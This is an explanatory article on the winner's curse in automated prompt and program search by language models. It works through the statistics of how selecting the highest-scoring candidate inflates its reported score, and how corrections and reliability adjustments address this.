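# The winner's curse in automated prompt and program search

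## How a search loop picks a winner and why its score is biased

The winner's curse in automated prompt and program search is a statistical bias. A search procedure writes many versions of a prompt or computer program, scores each on a limited test, keeps the version with the highest score and reports that score. The winner usually does worse on fresh test data, even when nobody cheats and the test is fair to every version. This happens because a version can come out on top by being good or by being lucky on the test, so choosing the highest score favors lucky versions as well as good ones.

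The bias is much older than language models, but they have made it more pressing. A person may try a dozen wordings in an afternoon, while a program that gets its wordings from a model can try thousands. The error in the winner's score grows with the number tried.

### The loop

A language model first proposes candidates, each of which is a prompt, program or other artifact. An evaluator, usually code that runs the candidate and marks the result, then gives each candidate a selection score on the selection set, a list of m test items such as maths questions with known answers. The loop keeps the top scorer, often shows it to the language model to guide the next round of proposals, and logs its score as progress. If the loop never rescores old winners, the logged best score can only rise or stay level, so the curve looks like improvement even when later winners are no better than earlier ones.

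Six systems recur in research on such loops. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) gives a language model pairs of inputs and outputs and prompts it for an instruction that would have produced them. It generates many candidates this way, scores them on training examples and keeps the best. It can also run a further round on paraphrases of the top candidates. OPRO (Optimization by Prompting, Google DeepMind, 2023) gives the model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and prompts it for new ones that would score higher. The scores therefore affect what the model writes next as well as which instruction wins.

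MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, an open-source framework for building software out of several language-model calls. It drafts instructions and worked examples for each call, then searches the combinations with Bayesian optimization, a method that uses past scores to predict which untried combinations are promising. To save money, it scores most combinations on small batches and uses the full selection set only for those with the best averages. GEPA (2025) has a model read transcripts of the system's runs, along with written feedback, and revise the prompt. It keeps candidates that do best on at least one item, to preserve a variety of strategies, and at the end returns the candidate with the highest average.

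The other two systems, both from Google DeepMind, search for programs. FunSearch (2023) prompts a model to rewrite one function inside a fixed program, runs the result, and stores working versions in a database that supplies examples for later prompts. AlphaEvolve (2025) extends the method to whole code files and to several metrics at once. DeepMind has applied it to problems including matrix multiplication and the scheduling of Google's data centres.

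People run the same loop by hand. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) reworded a planning prompt until GPT-4.1 solved 8 of 10 tasks, then worked in the opposite direction until it solved only 3. Both prompts read like sensible instructions, and Silver doubted that a reviewer could tell from the wording how much either had been tuned. The true difference between them is hard to know, because the gap is only five tasks and Silver stopped in each direction once he had the score he wanted.

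### Where the noise comes from

A candidate's true quality is the score it would get with unlimited fresh items and repeated runs. Its selection score differs from its true quality by random noise with standard deviation σ. This noise has three sources.

A candidate's score is noisy because the selection set is a finite sample of items and because individual answers vary randomly. For questions marked right or wrong, a candidate with true accuracy p, scored on m items, has a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)/m) from both sources together. At 70% accuracy, σ is 4.6 percentage points with 100 items and 1.4 with 1,000. All candidates share some of this error, because a hard sample of questions lowers every score without changing the ranking. The rest differs between candidates, because a prompt's wording may happen to suit the sampled questions, and this part can change which candidate is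 chosen.

Model outputs are a second source of noise. Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If another model judges the answers, its verdicts can vary too. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of items.

The third source is the random seed of a training process or a long run. When a candidate is a recipe for training a network, its score depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Searches over agents, which are programs in which a model acts over many steps, have a similar problem because a chance event early in a run can determine its outcome. With a lucky seed, a mediocre candidate can score higher than a better one.

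An exact and exhaustive score has no noise. FunSearch, for example, looked for large cap sets, which are collections of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. The evaluator can check every triple and count the points exactly, so picking the largest of a million counts introduces no bias. FunSearch also looked for rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. It scored each rule on a sample of packing problems, so the score was an estimate of how the rule would do on others. Exposure to the winner's curse therefore depends on the evaluator and can differ between tasks in the same system.

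### Why the highest score is too high

An estimate is unbiased if its errors cancel out on average. Selection scores can easily be unbiased for a candidate chosen in advance, since its average score over many fresh selection sets would approach its true quality. But a search loop uses the noisy scores themselves to pick the winner, so a candidate is more likely to win when its noise is positive. Winning scores therefore mostly contain positive noise, and their errors don't cancel out.

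*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example in which selection alone causes the bias. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated separately with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, even though the option it belongs to is still worth zero. This gap grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so for three equal options the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 85% of a standard deviation on average. With the 4.6 points of noise from the 100-question test, and assuming independent errors, the winner among three equally good prompts would look almost four points better than it is, on average.

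Three quantities need keeping apart here:

- Inflation is the chosen candidate's selection score minus its true quality.
- Overstatement is the gain over the starting candidate as measured on the selection set, minus the real gain.
- Selection regret is the best candidate's true quality minus the chosen one's.

Suppose a loop starts from one prompt, tries three more, and scores all four on the same 100 questions.

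| Prompt | True quality (%) | Selection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 57 |
| A | 66 | 64 |
| B | 63 | 70 |
| C | 61 | 62 |

The loop keeps B and logs its score of 70. B's true score is 63, so the inflation is 7 points. The logged gain over the starting prompt is 13 points but the real gain is 3, so the overstatement is 10 points. The overstatement exceeds the inflation because the starting prompt happened to score 3 points below its true score. The selection regret is 3 points, because the loop passed over A, whose true score is 66.

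A fresh test of B would lower its reported score to about 63, correcting the inflation, but it would not reduce the regret, because A would still be discarded. B is still a real improvement on the starting prompt. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, writing that the curse lies in a naive estimate that is too optimistic, and that the decision itself need not be bad.

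If the loop scores the starting prompt once and nobody chose that prompt for its score, the luck in that score averages out, so the measured gain overstates the real one by the winner's inflation on average. If somebody had already tuned the starting prompt by hand on the same questions, as Silver did, its score is inflated too, and the measured gain overstates the real one by less.

A short proof of the bias in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, assumes only that scores are unbiased, so errors need not be normal and options need not be equal. Rearranging the proof slightly shows how inflation and regret relate. Inflation equals regret plus a second term, which is the winner's selection score minus the best candidate's true quality. In the example, that is 7 = 3 + 4. The winner scored at least as high as the truly best candidate, so the second term is at least as large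 as the noise in the best candidate's score, which averages zero. Average inflation is therefore at least as large as average regret, and since regret is never negative, average inflation cannot be negative either.

Inflation and regret can still move in different directions. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, Δ standard deviations of noise apart. A simulation error made the article's inflation figures for these options too low, and their *Correction to* the article (2007) raised them. At Δ = 1, the average inflation is 0.54, where the article had 0.22, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At Δ = 2, the inflation is 0.21 and the choice is right 92% of the time. Calculating the regret for the same set-up gives zero when the options are equal, about 0.32 at Δ = 1 and about 0.16 at Δ = 2.

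The winner's score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good and the choice between them matters least. Once a loop's proposals have become small variations on one good prompt, they are nearly equally good, so picking the wrong one does little harm, but the logged score can keep rising because of noise. How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how large the true differences between candidates are compared with the noise.

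Correlated errors, by contrast, reduce the bias. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner looks too good on average. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. Prompts that tend to succeed and fail on the same questions fall between these two cases.

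### Oil leases and the names of the curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. According to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, it first appeared in a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell of Atlantic Richfield. The company's predecessor had once won nearly everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and was then short of money for a couple of years. Capen, Clapp and Campbell argued that even if a company's estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids on, its estimates for the tracts it wins will tend to be too high.

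Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes a classroom experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson in which students bid for jars of coins or other small objects, each jar worth $8. The average guess at the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Thaler distinguishes a harsher form of the curse, in which the winner pays more than the prize is worth, from a milder form, in which the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, even if the winner still makes a profit.

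Inflation corresponds to the milder meaning, but the auction differs from a search loop in several ways. In this kind of auction, many bidders each estimate the value of one prize that is worth the same to all of them, while in a loop one evaluator scores many candidates of different quality. Selection regret has no counterpart among the bidders' estimates, since they all concern the same tract. A bidder also sees only its own estimate and has to guess the others, whereas whoever runs a loop can see all N scores, which helps considerably in correcting the winner's score.

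Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, reserve the term for bidders who lose money because they fail to allow for what winning reveals about their estimate. They complain that many economists also apply it to the gap between an item's expected value given a win and its expected value without that condition, even when bidders have fully allowed for the gap. In Kagel and Levin's usage, a careful bidder avoids the curse by bidding less, and whether experienced firms do so is an empirical question. Thaler reports that one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss, while another analysis of the same sales found profits under different assumptions. In a search loop, by contrast, the winner's raw score is inflated however sophisticated the operator is, and the only open question is whether anyone corrects for it.

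Work on decisions inside organisations came closer to the search problem. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March used the term "postdecision surprise" for outcomes that are systematically worse than the decision maker expected, and showed that this disappointment arises when there is great uncertainty or there are many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. Keith Brown had made a similar point in 1974 about firms that pick a few investment projects from a long list.

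Smith and Winkler coined "optimizer's curse" in 2006 for the case where one decision maker, with no auction or rivals, ranks options by noisy estimates and picks the top one. Strictly speaking, this is the correct term for what happens in prompt and program search.

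## How inflation grows with the number of candidates

When N candidates are equally good and their noise is independent and normal, the winner's average inflation is σ·e_N. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score, and e_N, the expected maximum, is the average of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For three candidates, e_3 is 0.85, which matches Smith and Winkler's example, where the highest estimate among three worthless options averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the truth.

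### Equal candidates with independent noise

Ben-Haim's proof implies that average inflation cannot be negative. The highest score is never below the best candidate's score, so the mean of the highest score is at least the highest of the candidates' mean scores. The two are equal only if the same candidate scores highest every time. When equally good candidates have independent noise, different ones score highest at different times, so the winner's score is too high on average.

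The size of the effect takes a little more work. The largest of N draws falls below some value x only if all N do, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single standard normal draw falls below x. Turning this into an average gives

e_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. The factor N is there because any of the draws could be the largest, and the last factor is the chance that the others all fall below it.

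The integral has no general closed form, but it is easy to compute. Older statistical tables list the expected range of a sample (the highest value minus the lowest), which is twice the expected maximum, e_N, because the bell curve is symmetric (*Order statistics for normal distributions*, 2022). *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives ranges of 1.693 for three draws, 3.078 for ten and 5.015 for a hundred, so e_N is half of each. For other sizes, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula (0.2069·ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for N from 2 to 100 million. It gives 3.24 at N = 1,000.

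Many papers use a cruder approximation, √(2 ln N), which is really an upper bound. The table compares the two.

| N | e_N | √(2 ln N) | Excess of the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |

The bound is least accurate when there are few candidates, and prompt search often compares only a handful per round. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study loops that compare four rewrites at a time, and they note that the bound gives 1.67 in this case, while the correct value is 1.03. At a million candidates, the bound is still 8% too high. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend dropping it unless the sample is "fantastically large". They replace it with the value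 that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/N. For N = 10,000, this gives 3.86, and the exact value is 3.85.

The difference matters because overestimating the winner's luck leads people to dismiss real improvements. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 noisy measurements, 60 of which contained a real signal. With a cut-off at √(2 ln N), they detected 6.2 of the 60 on average. With the best of three lower cut-offs, they detected 13.6, but with somewhat more false alarms.

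Inflation keeps growing with N, but slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97σ, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73σ, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61σ. Doubling the inflation of a ten-candidate search takes between 500 and 600 candidates. The first few candidates beyond the starting one therefore account for a large share of the inflation, and someone who compares ten prompts by hand already has 40% of the inflation of a search over 10,000.

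### A test with 200 questions

Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 70% and the selection set has 200 items. The standard error of each candidate's measured accuracy is then σ = √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.24 percentage points. Multiplying σ by e_N gives the winner's average inflation.

| N | Normal formula, 200 items | Exact binomial, 200 items | Normal formula, 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
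| 10 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 6.2 |

A search over 1,000 of these prompts would report a winner at about 80%, and that winner would go on to score 70%.

The number of correct answers out of 200 follows a binomial distribution, so the normal formula is only approximate. At 70% accuracy, a score has less room to rise than to fall, which makes the upper tail thinner than the normal distribution's. The formula overestimates the inflation by less than 0.1 point with ten candidates and by about half a point with 10,000.

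The formula is less accurate when true accuracy is close to 100%. For 10,000 candidates with a true accuracy of 95%, each scored on 200 questions, it predicts 5.9 points of inflation, which would give the winner an impossible score of 100.9%. The exact inflation is 4.6 points, for an average winning score of 99.6%. A search that produces a nearly perfect score on 200 questions may therefore have found nothing better than the 95% prompts it started with.

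Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so using four times as many items halves the inflation at every N. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises e_N by only 54%, and using 2.4 times as many items would bring the inflation back to where it was. But all 10,000 candidates have to be scored on the larger set of items, so the search needs about 240 times as many evaluations in total.

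If the total number of runs is fixed instead, a wider search also leaves fewer items per candidate, which increases inflation further. With 20,000 runs and candidates that are all 70% accurate, testing ten candidates on 2,000 items each produces 1.6 points of inflation, while testing a hundred on 200 items each produces 8.1.

When candidates differ in quality but their scores are equally noisy, these figures are an upper limit on the inflation, because the noise in the winner's score is at most the largest in the pool and is often smaller.

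### The chance that some candidate passes a test

Statisticians also study this luck as the problem of multiple comparisons. Suppose a candidate counts as an improvement if it passes a significance test at the 5% level, so a candidate no better than the baseline passes 5% of the time. If the noise is independent across N such candidates, they all fail with probability 0.95^N, and at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95^N. This second probability, called the family-wise error rate, is 40% for 10 candidates, just over half for 14 and 99% for 100.

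A significance test that ignores the number of candidates gives almost no protection against mistaking luck for improvement. In the 200-question example, with the baseline known to be exactly 70%, a prompt passes such a test with about 151 correct answers, or 75.5%. The best of 100 equally good prompts scores 78% on average, well above that threshold.

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each is tested at the 0.05% level and must beat the baseline by 10.7 points to pass, instead of 5.3. The correction is valid whether or not the candidates' errors are independent, though it is stricter than necessary when the errors are positively correlated.

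The family-wise rate is the chance of at least one false alarm, and it has nearly reached its limit by N = 100. Inflation is the average amount that luck adds to the winner's score, and it keeps growing as N increases. An operator who knows only that a false alarm is almost certain cannot tell whether to discount the winner's score by 8 points or 12.

Rankings of language models have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examines whether the top model on a leaderboard is really the best one, using data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. When the benchmark's prompts were redrawn at random, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Separate confidence intervals around each model's score do not help, because each interval covers one model chosen in advance. The paper proposes reporting a set of models that has a 95% chance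 of containing the best one.

### How the bias builds up item by item

The halving rule can also be derived by following a test item by item. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) treat each candidate's running total of correct answers, minus its expected total, as a random walk that takes a step with each new item. They define the selection premium at each point as the average apparent gain from waiting for one more item before naming a winner, compared with naming the current leader now. The total bias after m items is the sum of the m premiums.

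A premium is never negative, because waiting still allows a switch to another candidate. It is zero when there is only one candidate or when the leader is so far ahead that no single item could change the order. It is largest when all candidates are tied.

With normal noise, the summed bias over m test items is exactly proportional to √m, so the i-th item adds an amount proportional to √i − √(i − 1). The second item adds 41% as much as the first, the tenth adds 16%, and each item from the 26th onwards adds less than 10%. This pattern holds for any number of candidates and any correlation between their errors. It also holds approximately for other finite-variance noise on long tests, where the first quarter of the items produces half of the total bias and the first 1% produces a tenth.

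As the number of test questions grows, the winning prompt gets more answers right by luck, but its reported score becomes more accurate because the score is an average. If 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best scorer gets about 8 more correct answers than expected on 50 questions, and about 16 more on 200. This inflates its score by roughly 16 percentage points on 50 questions and 8 on 200.

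De la Pena and colleagues also say that the bias arises mainly in the first √m or so of the m test items, after which a leader has emerged and growth effectively stops. This claim is stronger than their theorem supports for equally good candidates. With 200 items, √m is about 14, and the first 14 items produce only about a quarter of the total bias. Equally good prompts can keep changing rank until the end of the test, so a lasting leader emerges only if one candidate is truly better.

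### The tail of the noise sets the growth law

The results so far assume normal or nearly normal noise. When N is large, the winner's score depends on the upper tail of the noise distribution, so the rate at which inflation grows with N depends on how quickly large positive errors become rare. The next table gives the expected maximum for four noise distributions, each scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one.

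| N | Uniform (bounded) | Normal | Exponential | Power law, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 32.0 |

Uniform noise cannot exceed √3 standard deviations, and after a few dozen candidates the winner's luck is close to that limit. Normal noise has no limit, but large values become rare so fast that the expected maximum grows only like the square root of ln N. With exponential noise, large values become rare more slowly, and each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 standard deviations. In the last column, the chance of a draw larger than x falls like 1/x³ and the expected maximum grows like the cube root of N, so a thousandfold increase in candidates multiplies the winner's luck by roughly ten.

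Some noise has tails so heavy that it has no average. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, for which DasGupta and colleagues show that the typical (median) maximum grows in direct proportion to N, so doubling the number of candidates doubles the typical maximum noise.

The four columns hardly differ with ten candidates, so you can't tell from a small search which law applies. With 10,000 candidates, the expected maximum ranges from 1.7 to 32 standard deviations across the columns.

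The normal column usually suits prompts marked right or wrong, because the score is an average over many items that can each contribute only a little, and such averages are close to normal. De la Pena and colleagues compared how the selection premium decays for ten candidates under five noise distributions, some with heavier tails than the normal, and found nearly identical curves. In another of their simulations, the bias grew with both N and m in almost the same way under two bounded kinds of noise.

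However, averaging works less well far out in the tail, so inflation can still depart from the formula, in either direction, when the selection set is small and N is very large. A score close to 100% behaves like the bounded column. A program's measured speed, an average in which one item can outweigh all the others, and the errors of a learned reward model may behave more like the columns on the right.

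### Candidates that share their errors

The independence assumption is wrong in almost every real search, because candidates share much of their noise. They are usually rewrites of one another, and the same model runs them on the same items.

The simplest model of this splits each candidate's noise into two parts. One part, c, is the same for all candidates, and the other, η, is individual and independent. If any two candidates' noise has correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Since c is added to every score, it cannot affect which score is highest, so

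highest noise = c + (highest of the N individual parts).

The shared part averages zero over fresh selection sets. The individual parts are independent with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), so the average inflation is σ√(1 − ρ)·e_N. Hu and Tang derive the same result in a more general model where the candidates may differ in quality.

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same inflation. For 1,000 equally good prompts on the 200-question test, correlation has the following effect.

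| Correlation ρ | Average inflation (points) | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 56 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 4 |

As the correlation rises, the effective number of candidates falls much faster than the inflation, because e_N grows so slowly with N that removing most of a large pool changes the expected maximum only a little. The effective number also depends weakly on N. At ρ = 0.9, a search with ten times as many candidates would be equivalent to between five and six independent candidates instead of four.

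The shared error no longer contributes to the bias, but it still moves the reported score. If 100 prompts with 70% accuracy are scored on 200 items with independent noise, the winner's score is 8.1 points too high on average and varies around that figure by only 1.4 points from one selection set to the next. With ρ = 0.9, it is 2.6 points too high on average but varies by 3.1. Subtracting the average inflation would give a dependable score in the first case, but in the second the score could still easily be 3 points off in either direction. Only different or additional items reduce that error; trying fewer candidates does not.

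Comparing the winner with the starting prompt on the same items removes much of the shared error, because an easy sample raises both scores. Hu and Tang therefore use gains over the incumbent, the prompt that the loop currently keeps. This comparison adds another shared error, because the incumbent's luck is subtracted from every candidate's gain. That luck also averages to zero on fresh items, but not when the incumbent won earlier on the same items.

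Hu and Tang's experiments show how similar real candidates can be. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving maths problems. The per-item difference in score between a rewrite and its incumbent had a variance of about 0.03 to 0.2, compared with 0.42 for two unrelated prompts at 70% accuracy. At that accuracy, the measured variances correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 between the two prompts' scores.

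Their method also gives the individual noise directly, without an estimate of ρ, because the loop already records whether each candidate got each item right. The variance of the individual noise is half the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates, divided by m. In their runs, this half-variance was 0.44 to 0.60 times the per-item variance of the difference between a candidate and the incumbent. The ratio would be one half if all the prompts, including the incumbent, differed equally from one another. If the per-item variance of the difference from the incumbent is 0.1 and the ratio is one half, the individual noise on 200 items is 1.6 points, and the best of 100 equally good rewrites has 4.0 points of inflation instead of 8.1.

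Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, while independent mistakes would have produced 62%. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the inflation by more than a third compared with independent models. These models had different architectures and came from many research groups, so prompts written for a single model might be even more alike.

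Mania and colleagues bounded the error of every score instead of estimating the average inflation. They calculated how many models one could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the truth. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity between models, allows about 257,000. Accounting for the measured similarity allows about four times as many. On a smaller image benchmark, they also found high similarity among the models produced by two automated searches, one over training settings and one over network designs.

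Rewrites that succeed and fail on the same questions often have nearly the same true quality, so a pool that has little inflation because its rewrites are similar may also contain none that is much better than the others.

### A measurement on pools of real prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a preprint posted in August 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, measures the effect directly. It uses a "correctness matrix", a table with one row per candidate prompt, one column per test item, and a right or wrong mark in each cell. Filling in the table requires running every prompt on every item once. An experimenter can then draw any number of rows and columns at random, pick the row with the best score on those columns, and compare that score with the row's accuracy on other items, without running the model again.

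The preprint uses four such matrices, covering three text classification tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive or negative (SST-2), telling subjective sentences from objective ones (Subj) and sorting news stories by topic (AG News). The models are small, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. N ranges from 1 to 100 and m from 20 to 200. As the theory predicts, the bias grew with N and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m. On Subj, with 100 candidates and 100 items, the bias was 8.8 points.

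The preprint also estimates the effective number of candidates in two ways. By these estimates, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. One estimate works backward from the observed gap between the winner and the pool. The other, called a participation ratio, measures how evenly the variation in the matrix is spread over independent directions.

The abstract seems inconsistent about how correlation between candidates affects the bias. It says real pools inflate the bias "beyond the independent-candidates textbook case". But a small effective number of candidates means less inflation than in the independent case, and the abstract also reports that a correction based on the full number of candidates overshoots. It is unclear what comparison the first statement is making.

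The mathematics supports the second reading. For normal noise of a given size, positive correlation can only lower the expected maximum, and even the worst possible dependence raises it very little. However the candidates' errors are related, the largest error is at most any chosen threshold plus the sum of the amounts by which individual errors exceed it. DasGupta and colleagues use this inequality, from earlier work by Lai and Robbins. With a suitable threshold, it limits the average inflation of the best of 100 candidates to 2.67σ, 6% more than the 2.51σ for independent candidates. If a real pool shows much more bias than the independent formula predicts, something other than correlation must be the cause, such as a wrong value for σ.

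An estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 cannot be the effective number of candidates in the sense used here, at least for the Subj result. A score on 100 right-or-wrong items has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so even four independent candidates would produce only about 5 points of inflation. Producing the 8.8 points found on Subj would take at least 16 independent candidates.

The participation ratio may give a low estimate partly because it doesn't measure how many independent prompts would produce the same inflation. When all pairs among N prompts have the same correlation ρ, the ratio equals N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ²). For 105 prompts with ρ = 0.53, that is 3.5, but the same pool has as much inflation as about 15 independent prompts. This does not explain why the other estimate, which starts from the observed gap, was just as low.

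Prompts written by a language model in the style of APE had an effective number of only 0.017 to 0.041 per prompt, against 0.14 to 0.24 for both handwritten prompts and paraphrases. This held on all three tasks and surprised the researchers, who had expected the APE-style prompts to be more varied. But the measure gives smaller groups a higher value per prompt, even when the prompts are equally similar. At a correlation of 0.7, the participation ratio is 0.18 per prompt in a group of 10 and 0.025 in a group of 80. Unless the groups were about the same size, the result is weak evidence that language models write less varied prompts than people do.

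The preprint then compares six ways of reporting the winner's score:

- leaving it uncorrected;
- splitting the items, with one part for choosing and the other for scoring;
- subtracting an allowance for luck based on the full number of candidates;
- subtracting an allowance based on the effective number;
- cross-fitting, which splits the items and then swaps the roles of the parts;
- estimating the bias by resampling the items (the bootstrap).

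The comparison used three criteria for each correction method: its remaining bias, its mean squared error and how often its 90% intervals contained the true value. The allowance based on the effective number of candidates beat the one based on the full number on all three, and it matched or beat every other method on mean squared error. The allowance based on the full number overcorrected so much that it was worse than no correction.

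That last result is expected for similar prompts, especially if the allowance is the usual σ√(2 ln N), which is too large even for independent prompts. This overestimate could also have made the better method look more accurate than it is. With an effective number of 3.5, the formula gives 1.58σ, which is the expected inflation for about 11 independent candidates. If the effective number was too low, the formula's overestimate would partly cancel that error.

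The researchers also compared the resampling with a live search by EvoPrompt, an optimizer that combines and mutates prompts with a genetic algorithm. Drawing the same N and m from the stored matrices reproduced the live run's bias on all three tasks, within a band meant to contain 90% of outcomes. This supports using a stored matrix to estimate the bias of one round of selection. It is weaker evidence about long searches that keep returning to the same items, because it covers only one live run per task.

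Finally, the preprint covers how to divide a fixed budget of N × m runs to find a good prompt. On tasks where the prompts were already near their accuracy ceiling, the best division used almost the whole budget on items. On a task with more room for improvement, trying more prompts kept helping, even though each added very little to the effective number. The inflation formula cannot explain that difference because it assumes that all candidates are equally good, and a wider search helps only when some are better than others.

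## How much of the winner's lead is real

If candidates differ in quality, the winner's lead over the rest comes partly from quality and partly from luck. A simple model for separating the two assumes that true quality is normally distributed across candidates with standard deviation s, and that each selection score is true quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

### Splitting the lead

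The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, and their variances add. Selection scores therefore have a variance of s² + σ², and the expected highest of N scores is e_N standard deviations above the average:

measured lead over the average candidate = e_N·√(s² + σ²).

The line that best predicts quality from score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. Since noise is unrelated to quality, the covariance is just s², and the slope is s²/(s² + σ²). This slope is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences. In the normal model the line gives the correct average quality at every score, including the highest, so multiplying the measured lead by the reliability gives the real lead. The rest is inflation:

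real lead = e_N·s²/√(s² + σ²)

inflation = e_N·σ²/√(s² + σ²).

The winner's lead tends to shrink on a fresh test because of regression to the mean. With a reliability of 0.3, candidates that score ten points above average are typically only three points better than average, so their lead on a fresh test will be about that size.

Plant and animal breeders call the same result the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yield, the next generation's improvement equals the parents' lead over the herd multiplied by heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation in yield that parents pass on, and it corresponds to reliability.

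In the example with 200 test items and an average accuracy of 70%, σ is 3.24 points. Suppose s is 2 points, so that about two thirds of the prompts have a true accuracy between 68% and 72%. The reliability is then 4/14.5, or 0.28. The best of 1,000 prompts has a measured lead of 12.3 points, of which 3.4 are real and 8.9 are inflation. It scores about 82%, but its true accuracy is about 73%.

These leads are measured against the average candidate, which may be worse than the starting prompt. If the candidates are on average 4 points worse than the starting prompt, the winner appears to beat that prompt by 8.3 points but is really 0.6 points worse.

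When candidates share part of their noise, the formulas should include only the part specific to each candidate. With a correlation of 0.8 between candidates' errors, the measured lead in the example falls to 8.0 points and the real lead rises to 5.2. These figures assume that the true differences between candidates stay the same size, which is doubtful for such similar prompts.

### What a wider search buys

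The real lead and the inflation are both proportional to e_N, so a wider search raises them by the same factor. In the example, each real point comes with 2.6 points of inflation, whatever the number of candidates.

| N | Measured lead | Real lead | Inflation | Real lead of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
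| 10,000 | 14.7 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 7.7 |

The winner of the widest search has the most inflated score and is also the best winner in the table. An inflated score is therefore no sign of a bad choice, and cutting the search back to ten prompts to get a less inflated score would give a worse prompt. The last column, e_N·s, is the lead of the truly best prompt in the pool. The winner achieves 53% of that lead (the square root of the reliability) at every N, so the average selection regret, which is the shortfall from the best prompt, grows from 1.5 points to 3.7 as the search widens.

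Adding test items, by contrast, lowers the reported score. With 800 items instead of 200, the best of 1,000 prompts has a measured lead of only 8.3 points, but 5.0 of those points are real. The selected prompt is better even though its reported score is lower, which matters when dividing a budget between candidates and items.

Small differences in true value only slightly reduce the inflation. In the example of three options with evenly spaced true values, the 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler gives an average inflation of 0.85 standard deviations of noise when the options are equal. When they are 0.4 standard deviations apart, the inflation is still 0.78, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one only half the time. At a spacing of 3 standard deviations, the inflation falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

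### When the ranking itself goes wrong

If all scores are equally noisy, adjusting them for reliability shrinks every lead by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged, so the highest scorer is still the best choice. The adjustment can change the order when some scores are noisier than others, for example because the search tested some candidates on a small batch of items and others on the full set.

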